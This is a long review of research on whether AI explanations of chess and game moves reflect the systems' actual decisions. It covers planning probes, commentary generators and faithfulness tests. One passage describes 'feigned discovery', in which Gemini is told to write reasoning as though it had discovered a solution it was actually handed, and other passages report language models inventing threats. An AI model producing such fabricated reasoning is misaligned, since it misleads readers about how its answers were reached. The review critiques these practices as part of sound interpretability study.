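The clearest accounts of look-ahead come from Sokoban, a simpler game in which a player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error. Nobody had given it a search procedure or a model of how the boxes move, yet it played as if it planned ahead, and it did better with extra time to compute before moving.

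The network processes each position several times before moving, and keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict which direction the player will next step onto a square from, and which direction the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe that read only the 32 numbers for the square did far better than one that read the raw board, and adding the eight neighbouring squares helped very little.

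When the answers are drawn as arrows on the grid, they form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. Several paths develop at a time as the network computes, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network starts with a short route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also found that they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering its internal representation of the arrows.

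Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain sets of its internal numbers, which they call path channels, store future moves. The learned weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position on the grid, which lets them extend a path square by square. When a path meets an obstacle, the network writes a negative value. The same weights carry that value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that the network can switch to another route.

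This makes short, faithful explanations possible. "It is walking around the box to push it left onto the upper target" describes a plan that the network stores, and rewriting that plan changes the network's behaviour. Even a contrastive question, such as why the network didn't take the short route, can have a good answer. If the network dropped that route because a wall blocked it, one can watch the negative value erase it.

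Sokoban is unusually well suited to tracing a network's look-ahead. It has no opponent and no randomness, so a plan can be a single path instead of a tree of replies. The plan also has the same layout as the grid. A chess network may select a move without storing anything as definite as a route.

### From a pathway to a sentence

A single chess position produces 57,600 feature activations, with 30 active features on each of 64 squares in each of 30 modules. A pathway keeps 200 of them, or about one in 290, and a sentence can mention two or three. Some information is lost before this selection because the replacement layers don't reproduce the network exactly. Their errors are up to 30% of the size of a module's output, and in the worst modules the layers explain only a little over 60% of the output's variation. Similar errors were also the main obstacle to compact proofs about much smaller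 networks.

Lin and colleagues steer features in the original network, so the effects they measure are real despite these errors. They don't report the opposite test, keeping only the 200 features and checking whether the network still prefers the same move. Without that test, nobody can say what share of the decision the pathway accounts for.

The obvious way to shorten a pathway is to group similar features. The three attention features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 have very similar patterns, so they can reasonably be described together as "the bishop protects h7". But blocking that information reduced the probability of the mate by only about a fifth, even though the mate fails completely without the bishop. The network presumably represents the bishop's role in other features too. A sentence about a chess fact can therefore be more or less faithful than the features used to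 support it, and the only way to tell is to find and remove everything in the network that represents that fact.

Other moves depend on several facts. In one middlegame position, BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. According to Lin and colleagues, the move's pathway includes opening a file for the rook, preparing a queen check on f7, making room for the bishop to develop, moving the knight away from an attack by Black's bishop, and Black's likely reply. An annotator who cited the open file would be naming part of the pathway, but couldn't tell whether it was the main reason or a minor one without steering results for each part. Active features are also about as likely to lower a move's probability as to raise it, so a list of points in the move's favour leaves out much of what the network computed.

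All the Leela experiments explain the network's preference, which is only one input to the move the full engine plays. The preference and the move can differ greatly, as in the mating position. With its search switched on, Leela would try Qxh7 within its first few look-aheads, find that the game is over, and play it. The pawn on g2 would have delayed that by a fraction of a second, and the correct explanation of the engine's move would be that Qxh7 is checkmate.

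## How are an engine's decisions turned into sentences?

Tracing a network's look-ahead produces diagrams that someone still has to put into words. Other researchers build programs that write the words directly, which they call verbalization. Such a program combines the information it receives about the position with what it has learned about how chess comments usually sound. It can write a fluent sentence even about things it has no information on, so the first thing to know about each method is what the text generator receives.

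### Learning from annotators

In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues collected 11,578 annotated games from the chess forum GameKnot, with 298,000 pairs of a move and a human comment. Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, used these pairs to train a generator with a chess engine inside it. Different kinds of comment draw on different information:

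| Kind of comment | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| What the move does | the position and the move |
| How good it is | the positions before and after it, and the change in winning chances |
| Comparison with another move | the move played and the engine's favourite, with the resulting positions |
| Plans | the moves the engine expects next |
| The overall situation | the move played and the expected continuation |

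The third kind has the form of a contrastive explanation. The engine supplies the alternative but no reason for preferring it, so the generator has to learn reasons from the annotators. Its training minimizes

−log p(comment | position, move)

which means making the annotator's own words as probable as possible. This rewards plausibility, since a sentence does well if it resembles what a person would write there. It can't reward fidelity to an engine's decision, because the moves came from games between forum users and no engine chose them.

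Ten good chess players scored the comments from 1 to 5. One version of the program got 3.91 for accuracy and 3.51 for insight, about the same as the human comments (3.88 and 3.58). Fixed templates with blanks for pieces and squares claim very little, so they have few chances to be wrong. They scored higher for accuracy, at 4.03, but got only 3.02 for insight.

*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) gives the engine, Leela, more control. Leela chooses a tag, and the generator writes a comment to fit it. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) says this system sorts moves into grades from excellent to blunder. The engine therefore decides whether the comment praises the move, and the generator has to find reasons for the praise.

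### One queen move, five comments

Kim and colleagues tried to supply the grounds as well, using concepts from Leela's network:

1. They scored 200,000 positions for concepts such as king safety with Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, and kept the top and bottom 5% for each concept.
2. They found the direction v in Leela's internal activity that best separates these two groups.
3. For a given move, they calculated how far it shifts the activity z in that direction: v · (z after the move − z before it).
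4. They gave the most affected concepts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, together with the engine's evaluation and a list of all attacks on enemy pieces.

The directions sort positions correctly 91% of the time on average. But the data contain only extreme cases, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they sort the 90% of positions in between, where a single move will usually make a smaller difference.

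In their main example, Black moves the queen to d3:

| Source of the comment | Reason given for the move |
|---|---|
| Human annotator | exchanging rooks will give more chances to attack the king |
| Jhamtani and colleagues' program | the queen goes to a safe square |
| GPT-4o with the position and move | it avoids exchanges and keeps up the pressure |
| GPT-4o with an engine's evaluation as well | it attacks the rook on f1 and threatens to take it with check |
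| GPT-4o with the evaluation and three concepts | it supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3 |

Kim and colleagues mark the avoided exchanges and the threat to take the rook as false. The engine had supplied an evaluation and an expected reply, neither of which contains a threat, so GPT-4o invented one to explain the good score. It also wrote that the expected reply was meant "to create counter-play", but an engine's output doesn't include the purpose of a move.

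The three concepts in the last comment were pawns, Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can still stop) and White's king safety. The mention of a passed pawn therefore comes from Leela, but GPT-4o added the idea that it was the move's purpose. The calculation shows only that the queen move shifted Leela's activity in the direction associated with passed pawns, which could be a side effect of a move that is good for another reason. The annotator's reason, exchanging rooks, appears in none of the generated comments.

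Five players rated the comments on 50 moves. Correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 for GPT-4o alone to 0.43 with the engine and 0.60 with the concepts, close to the 0.62 for human comments. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 20%, but the share that misjudged long-term advantages stayed at 28%, so the extra information mainly prevented the simpler mistakes.

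### Connecting the network to the language model

Three concept names leave out nearly everything a network has computed. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes Leela's internal activity directly to a language model. While writing, the language model can query Leela about the current position or a hypothetical one. Each query returns a text list of the top moves with their probabilities and values, plus 1,024 numbers from Leela's second-to-last layer. A small network converts the numbers into 32 vectors, which the language model takes as input alongside the text.

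A language model scored the game commentary from this system, LLAMIA, at 0.75. It scored commentary from a version that was trained in the same way but received only the text at 0.40. Twelve skilled players made 180 comparisons and preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72% of them. When the 32 vectors described only the board, the score was 0.29, so the improvement comes from Leela's computation.

Harini and colleagues call the gap a "verbalization debt" and conclude that putting an engine's knowledge into text is a fundamental bottleneck. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that a short list of top moves is a bottleneck. A list of every legal move with its probability is also text, and it would contain some of the information they say is missing.

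The training rewards also come from the comments' scores, which don't measure whether a comment matches Leela's computation. In one position with a back-rank mate, the language model attended mostly to the mating pattern when its instructions named a player rated 2000, and more to material when they named one rated 1100. This may help it write for different readers, but Leela's reasons for preferring a move don't depend on the reader.

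### Pretending to discover the answer

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wen and colleagues started with the answer and had a language model write the reasoning. For about 40,000 puzzles, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the solution from Stockfish and the puzzle's theme and difficulty. They told it to write four to ten sentences as if it were working out the solution itself, without revealing that it had been given one. They trained a much smaller model, C1, on these texts, then rewarded it for finding the right first move in new puzzles.

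C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash without Stockfish's help and 76.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers call their technique "feigned discovery". Stockfish found each move by searching an enormous number of positions, and Gemini then wrote a story in which a grandmaster finds it in a few steps. The story is not a faithful account of how either program got the answer, and nobody intended it to be.

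C1's own explanations are harder to judge. It writes its reasoning before its move, so the words may help determine the move. In a smaller training run, leaving out the pretence lowered accuracy from about 20% to 16.3%, so the style of the training texts affects how well C1 plays. But the reward depends only on the move, so C1 can earn it with reasoning that doesn't support the move. On the hardest puzzles, training with the reward reduced accuracy from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suggest that on such puzzles the written reasoning may not capture the real logic.

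### How QUEEN works

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe a much stronger system. QUEEN chooses its own move and writes an explanation with a principal variation, using three components:

- The encoder is BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters. In each of its 15 layers, it holds 1,024 numbers for every square.
- The language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and had little or no specific training in chess.
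- The bridge consists of 16 cross-attention blocks, which let the language model draw on Leela's activity while it writes.

In simplified form, each block does this at every step of the writing:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · (sum of wₛ · vₛ over the 64 squares)

Here h is the language model's internal activity at the current word, and vₛ is Leela's information about square s, converted to the same format. The weight wₛ depends on how relevant that information is to h. The number α starts at 0, so the bridge has no effect at first, and its effect grows gradually during training. Successive blocks use information from successive layers of Leela, so the language model can access the intermediate stages of Leela's computation as well as the result.

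At the start, the language model can't interpret any of this. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the bridge on questions in four stages, keeping both Leela and the language model unchanged:

| Stage | Example question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after bishop to h4? | 99.97% |
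| Moves after given moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after pawn to e4? | 96.07% |

The questions in the last two stages are about positions up to eight moves ahead, and a program generates and checks all the answers. No other part of QUEEN's training includes a systematic check of whether statements about the board are true.

Next, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote explanations of 15,000 positions. The researchers discarded explanations that recommended illegal or bad moves, and used about 8,600 of the others to teach QUEEN the format. QUEEN then chose an acceptable first move in 73.9% of test puzzles, compared with 1.3% without the question stages and 9.7% with a written list of the pieces instead of Leela.

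### Merging explanations

QUEEN then improved by repeating this loop seven times, starting from roughly 400,000 positions each time:

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as bad, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. QUEEN explains the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the loop moves to that position and starts again from there.
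4. Otherwise, another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add any chess analysis of its own.
5. A program compares the merged explanation's principal variation with the original one at the first move where they differ. It discards the merged explanation if Stockfish prefers the original move.
6. The next version of QUEEN trains on the explanations that remain, usually about 250,000.

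Bhaskar and colleagues compare this with the Bellman update, a standard way of improving value estimates. For a game with two players, the update is

V(position) = the largest value of −V(position after the move), over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because each value is from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose White has only two moves to consider, a knight move to d5 and a pawn push:

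| | After the knight move | After the pawn push | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.6 for Black | +0.2 for Black | the larger of 0.6 and −0.2, so 0.6 for White |
| Explanation | Black can't drive the knight away from d5. | Black's knight reaches g4 and attacks the bishop. | Move the knight to d5, where Black can't drive it away. The pawn push lets Black's knight reach g4. |

The values alone determine the first row and the move that the merged explanation recommends. Qwen's instructions are to choose the move with the lowest value for the opponent, even if the prose makes another move sound better. The reasons are then fitted to that move.

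Suppose White's advantage after the knight move comes mostly from an extra pawn that the explanation doesn't mention. The value and the move are right, but the reason is wrong. Or suppose Black can drive the knight away with a pawn. The false sentence will probably remain after the merging, because Qwen may not correct the analysis and the filter compares only moves. The program replaces the explanation's numerical evaluation with Stockfish's but doesn't change the prose. Repeated Bellman updates correct a bad value, because each new value comes from positions further ahead. The loop has no similar way to correct a bad reason, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can spread through it.

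### Strength, lines and prose

Over successive rounds, QUEEN's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, was 1782, 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. These ratings use the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster has 2730. Each is based on only 32 games, so by a rough calculation its margin of error is about 150 points. The ups and downs of the last few rounds may therefore be chance, but QUEEN's lead over general-purpose models is far too large to be explained by chance.

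| | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| Puzzles: first move isn't a mistake | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary positions: first move isn't a mistake | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary positions: no mistake in the whole line | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Soundness of the moves discussed (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
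| Correct use of chess concepts (1–5) | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points, according to Stockfish. QUEEN has the best figures for both first moves and whole lines. But a line is supposed to show why the first move is good. When QUEEN's first move in a puzzle is acceptable, the rest of its line contains a mistake about 25% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemini and 21% for Sol. This comparison is slightly unfair to QUEEN, since the puzzles that only it gets right are probably harder. In ordinary positions, the figure is about 30% for all three.

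GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores in the last three rows, so it also graded its own explanations. Its instructions define a 3 for chess concepts as an explanation that is generally correct but seriously misdescribes some patterns. QUEEN's average is below 3, and also below the 2.94 of GPT-5.6 Luna, which plays far worse. The paper concludes that QUEEN's prose is about as coherent as that of the leading models. This is true for the moves the prose discusses, but not for the concepts.

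### A good argument for the move

One of the explanations in the paper recommends moving White's queen to c2. It rejects an immediate pawn push to e4 because Black can exchange pawns and then attack White's bishop with a knight on g4. This is a specific contrastive reason that a reader can check on a board. The explanation rejects a third move, a3, because it doesn't address the tension in the centre, but that is nearly as true of the queen move, so it hardly explains the preference. The text also describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

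Even an explanation without such errors would show only that the move is good. The judge compares the explanation with the position and Stockfish's analysis, not with QUEEN's computation, so it could get full marks even if QUEEN had picked the move for entirely different reasons.

The paper comes closest to addressing this problem when it tests whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's top choice and adds a justification afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose Leela's top move 46.2% of the time. So it does more than copy, but it could still choose a move in some other way and justify it afterwards. When the two disagree, QUEEN's explanation can't be an account of why Leela ranks its own move highest. Removing Leela or the question stages ruins QUEEN's play, which shows that its moves depend on the information that comes through the bridge, but not that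 its sentences describe that information correctly.

QUEEN writes from beginning to end, and in the printed example it announces the queen move before discussing either alternative. The written comparison with e4 therefore can't have led to the announcement, although the network may have made a similar comparison internally.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version whose first explanations came from templates based on Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, rather than from GPT-5.6 Sol. After three rounds of the loop, this version was rated 2497 and QUEEN was rated 2346. In the printed position, both recommend the same queen move and reject e4, but they reject it for different reasons. In QUEEN's line, Black wins the bishop for a knight and gets a small advantage, while in the other version's line the bishop retreats and the game is about equal. Each explanation might be faithful to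 its own model's choice, but the paper contains no experiment that could show this. One possible experiment is to block the bridge's information about the square g4 and see whether QUEEN still prefers the queen move to e4.

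## Do the sentences match the decisions?

Blocking what QUEEN receives about the square g4 would test one reason for one move, and it would require access to the network's internal activity. Every other reason would need a new experiment. To check hundreds of explanations with less work, researchers usually give each one to a reader, often another language model, and measure what the reader can do with it, such as naming the move, playing on as the engine would, or predicting what the system does when the situation changes. Another approach is to train a system so that the researchers already know the reasons for its decisions, then ask it to state them.

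### Guessing the move from its explanation

A good explanation of a pawn push should fit the pawn push better than it fits the other legal moves. Someone who reads it with the move blacked out should therefore be able to work out what the move was. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, receives an endgame puzzle, chooses a move and explains it.
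2. A program deletes the move from the explanation, along with all other chess notation for moves.
3. A language model called the decoder receives the position and the remaining text, and guesses the move.

Parfenova had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in 200 chess puzzles from Lichess and explain them in brief, calculating and teaching styles. A decoder model then tried to recover each chosen move from the explanation. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the chosen move in 38 to 40% of cases, depending on the style, and named the correct solution in only 6 to 9%. With Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B as the decoder, recovery of the chosen move fell to 6 to 10%.

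GPT-4.1-mini solved only 8% of the puzzles, which helps explain the gap between the chosen move and the correct one. Most of its explanations are for wrong moves, and a faithful explanation of a wrong move should lead the decoder to that move.

The drop with other decoders matters more. GPT-4.1-mini may have understood its own text better than they did, or it may have liked the same move again when it saw the same position. Giving it the position without any text would help to separate these possibilities, but Parfenova ran that control only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles. These are their success rates at recovering the chosen move:

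| What the decoder receives | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding the masked explanation to the position yields a gain of one to three percentage points over the position alone, but Parfenova can't rule out that the true gain is zero. Nearly all the useful information was in the notation, which just names the move.

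However, both decoders play chess very poorly. When Parfenova had them solve the puzzles themselves, Llama produced a legal move 7% of the time and Qwen 5%. In the control experiment, Llama gave no readable answer to 56% of the masked explanations, and these counted as failures. Among its readable answers, the masked explanation raised recovery from 9% to 17%. A strong player might learn much more from the same text.

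Deciding what to delete is also hard. The mask used for these results leaves in words such as "promotion", which reveals the move if only one pawn can promote. In a check of 60 explanations, 57% still contained clues of this kind. Parfenova's strictest mask removes these clues and every reference to a square, but it can also remove the reason for the move. In the castling example, a reader who isn't told that Black's queen could go to d4 can hardly tell what the danger was.

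### Text that misleads the reader

A second experiment measured how much an explanation changes a reader's preferences. Parfenova had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, score every legal move in 50 puzzles. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, so a move's score is the sum

score(move) = Σ log p(token | position, explanation, earlier tokens)

over the tokens that spell the move. With no explanation, the correct move was among the three highest-scoring moves in 36 to 42% of puzzles. Adding an explanation written for a different puzzle reduced this to between 22 and 30%. The falls were 16 points for brief explanations and 18 for calculating ones, both too large to put down to chance.

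So chess commentary that has nothing to do with the position can still affect the reader's choice. This is a problem for any test that uses a language model as the reader, because a change in its choice doesn't show that the text gave it any true information. Such tests may need to compare an explanation with an equally fluent but irrelevant one, as well as with no explanation.

Explanations that mention a familiar chess theme also make the move easier for the reader to recover, but the move is not reliably more likely to be correct. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move was recovered 55% of the time when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as a passed pawn, and 26% of the time when it didn't. The move was correct 14% of the time with such a mention and 11% without. In rook endings, recovery was 52% with a mention and 40% without, but the move was correct only 9% of the time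 with a mention, compared with 14% without. Mentioning a passed pawn strongly suggests that a pawn moved, whether or not pushing it was a good idea. The link with recovery could also be due to chance once Parfenova allows for differences in puzzle type, difficulty and length of text.

All these results come from weak players. GPT-4.1-mini made a legal move in about half the puzzles, and its legal moves typically lost more than four and a half pawns' worth of advantage. Of the other five models that Parfenova tried as players, four made legal moves less than 7% of the time. Perhaps there was little reasoning behind their moves for an explanation to convey. QUEEN plays at about the level of a grandmaster, and its explanations might do better.

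Trying to recover the move from its explanation can expose an explanation that would suit any move. But a model that pushes a pawn out of habit and then writes about a passed pawn will easily pass this test, because the invented reason points to the move it played.

### Playing on from a description

A player who understands an engine's plan should know what to do after the opponent replies, as well as what to play now. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, therefore test whether a description lets a reader play like the engine for several moves. They call the writing task strategy verbalization, and they produce the descriptions as follows:

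1. Stockfish finds the best move for the player who has to solve the puzzle.
2. It ranks the opponent's replies, and the program keeps the best three.
3. Stockfish finds the solver's best answer to each of these, and the process continues to the end of the puzzle.
4. A language model receives the resulting tree of moves and describes it in a few sentences.

The pruning in step 2 is essential. If the opponent moves m times and the program keeps k replies each time, the tree has to give the solver's move in

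1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ

positions. With two opponent moves and three replies, that is 13 positions. With all of the roughly 35 legal replies, it would be 1,261.

To test a description, the researchers give it to a player along with the puzzle. The player moves, and Stockfish picks the opponent's three best replies. The player answers each of them, and the game continues from whichever of the three resulting positions is worst for the player. When the puzzle ends, Stockfish evaluates the final position, and a formula from Lichess converts the evaluation into an estimated chance of winning:

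score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · c))

Here c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An equal position scores 0.50, an extra pawn about 0.59, and an advantage of three pawns about 0.75.

A description that covers only the expected line has a much harder time passing when the test follows the worst of three branches. But the test samples only a few replies, so a player's true worst case may be lower than the score. The scoring also relies on the engine having a clear best move in most puzzle positions, which we can't assume when auditing poker explanations.

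Cui and colleagues used 100 Lichess puzzles, with OpenAI's o3 as both the writer and the player:

| What o3 receives besides the position | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 |
| Text based on the puzzle's themes, such as "fork" | 0.648 |
| Text based on the pruned tree | 0.813 |
| The pruned tree itself | 0.851 |
| (Stockfish plays instead of o3) | 0.877 |

The text based on the tree closes about three quarters of the gap between o3 alone and Stockfish, while the tree itself closes 90%, so the writing loses some information, though not much. When o3 criticized and rewrote its own text three times, the score rose to 0.851, the same as for the tree. The same procedure made the texts of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, less useful to o3, and the score fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

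Themes alone gave o3 only a small gain, which is within the variation between runs. With gpt-oss-120b as the player, o3's text about the themes raised the score from 0.195 to 0.475. Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added concrete moves of its own to these texts, so part of the gain came from o3's chess knowledge rather than from the themes. In a printed example, o3 recommended an illegal queen capture. These results are relevant to systems that give a language model a few concept names and let it write the commentary, because a word like "fork" may correctly describe the engine's plan and still leave the reader, or the writer, to work out what the plan is.

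### A knight that was a rook

In one of the puzzles, Black's king has to capture a white rook on d6. Cui and colleagues print three descriptions of the position by o3, based on trees with one, three and five replies for White. All three recommend the capture, but the first two say that the king is taking a knight.

This mistake doesn't lower the player's score in the test, because the player makes the right move whatever it believes is on d6. The test measures how well a description passes on the engine's moves, and these descriptions are mostly lists of moves, such as "if White plays this, answer with that". Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it lets a player recover the engine's strategy. In the sense used here, such a description may have fidelity to what the engine would play but not to why. One could give a false reason for every move in the list without lowering the score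 of a player who follows the instructions.

Players don't always follow the descriptions, though. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 positions from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which o3 is much weaker. o3 scored 0.083 alone, 0.453 with the complete pruned tree, and 0.388 with a text based on the tree, while the best possible score was 0.651. They suggest that o3 treated the tree as a hint and still relied on its own judgment. The same description can therefore score well or badly depending on the reader.

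### Thirty students and a book for children

Cui, Ling and Ng also recruited 30 university students, most of them casual players, to solve 30 puzzles from grandmaster Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student got ten puzzles with no description, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a text that o3 had written from the pruned tree. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared equally often in all three conditions.

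| Description | Score against three replies | Score on the main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Written by a human | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| (Best possible) | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped, but the human text helped more when the opponent could choose between three replies, and o3's text helped more on the main line alone. These differences are only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.13, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

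The difference, if real, is surprising because o3's texts cover the replies used in the test, whereas the book often gives only one line. For one puzzle, the book explains that White gives up the queen temporarily and wins it back with a knight fork. o3's text lists answers to three black replies, but mistakes a white knight that captures a pawn for the queen. One student noticed a mistake of this kind. Perhaps a short statement of the idea lets people work out answers to other replies, while a list helps only if they follow it accurately.

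When o3 took the same test as a player, it did better with its own text than with the book's in both conditions, and on the main line it reached the best possible score. Someone who tested o3 instead of students would have concluded that machine-written text is better when the opponent can vary. Cui and colleagues regard this mismatch as a limitation of testing with language models.

The text grew more slowly than the tree. For the puzzle with the rook on d6, increasing the number of White's replies from one to five raised the number of moves in the tree from 3 to 11 but only about doubled the length of the text. In general, players did about equally well with the text and the tree. For long puzzles with six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read at once.

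The descriptions are shorter mostly because they use plainer wording and leave things out. In longer puzzles, o3 sometimes omitted whole branches. The descriptions are also short because they cover only a handful of the opponent's replies.

### Predicting what an agent does in a changed world

A reason such as "it made a pickaxe because it wants iron" says something about situations that haven't occurred. If it is true, the agent should behave differently when iron no longer matters. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, score explanations by checking such predictions. (Three of the team had earlier worked on supplying GPT-4o with concepts from Leela's network.)

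The benchmark uses Crafter, an open-world game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. It includes three policies trained with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder gets extra reward for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios has a policy, a situation and a question. One question is why Diamond Seeker makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, which calls for a contrastive explanation.

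The scoring works like this:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five hypotheses. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the situation, and the action that the claim predicts after the change.
2. A program makes the change and runs the policy.
3. The hypothesis is correct if the policy takes the predicted action.

The explanation's score is the share of its hypotheses that are correct. The language model chooses the tests, but the policy's behavior determines the results.

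| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The tools include input attribution and a program that edits the situation and reports the policy's new action. A language model can turn their output into fluent text without making it more faithful. Asking the model to reconsider its draft doesn't help either. When the researchers scored the original and reconsidered drafts together, the average difference was only 0.002.

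Their own method, in the last row, breaks the draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the situation, and removes those that fail. When both methods started from the same drafts, it did better than reconsideration alone in 34 of the 41 scenarios. It used 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version with tools but no testing.

An average of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The benchmark bases each explanation's tests on its own claims, so an explanation that makes a few modest claims may get easier tests than one that describes the whole policy. The method also checks claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses for scoring, which probably steers it towards claims that score well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the method with a version that makes the same number of queries without aiming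 them at specific claims. They also didn't have human readers predict the policies' behaviour.

Still, this test can catch errors that recovery and reconstruction can't. In one example, two of the policies take the same action in the same situation for different reasons. Any explanation that leads a reader to this action would pass a recovery test for both. After an edit, the policies can act differently, and then an explanation must describe the right policy to pass.

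### When common sense is enough

The same researchers also tried their method on programs that predict diabetes, credit risk and repeat offending from tables of data. Here each hypothesis is only about whether a change raises or lowers the program's prediction, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that had never examined the programs scored 0.74, while the method that tests its claims scored 0.70.

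It could do this because the programs had learned what most people would expect, for example that high glucose suggests diabetes. To check, the researchers removed the most important input from each program and retrained it. The uninformed model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while the method that tests its claims stayed at about 0.71.

In chess, too, someone who knows the game can often predict a strong engine's answer to a changed position without knowing anything about the engine, because the answer is a good move. An explanation gets credit for these predictions only if they are more accurate than those the reader would have made without it. The most informative positions are those where the engine does something a good player wouldn't expect, as when Leela's network nearly missed the mate in one.

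### Asking for the weights

Chess engines can't answer questions about their reasons, but a language model that makes decisions can. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found a way to check its answers. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 fictional customers. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Every customer has five secret weights between −100 and 100, and prefers the option with the higher value of

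w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the size of an attribute, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 60 − 20 = 40, and one with 0.25 and 0 scores 20, so he takes the first. This resembles an old chess engine's handwritten evaluation, except that nobody tells the model the weights.

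The experiment had three parts:

1. The models trained on 50 choices by each customer. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. The models made 50 new choices for each customer, and the researchers used a standard statistical method, logistic regression, to work out which weights would best account for them.
3. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers averaged ten answers per customer.

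The weights behind the new choices closely matched the secret weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) The weights the models stated correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Squaring these correlations shows that the statements account for only a quarter to a third of the variation in the weights. That is still far more than zero, given that the models had never seen the weights written down.

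Common sense about condos couldn't have helped the models report the weights, because the weights were random. Before training, the models' statements were almost unrelated to the new weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they chose and reported in separate conversations.

Plunkett and colleagues then showed the models the correct weights for half the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers say the highest correlation anyone has found between people's stated and actual weights is about 0.8.

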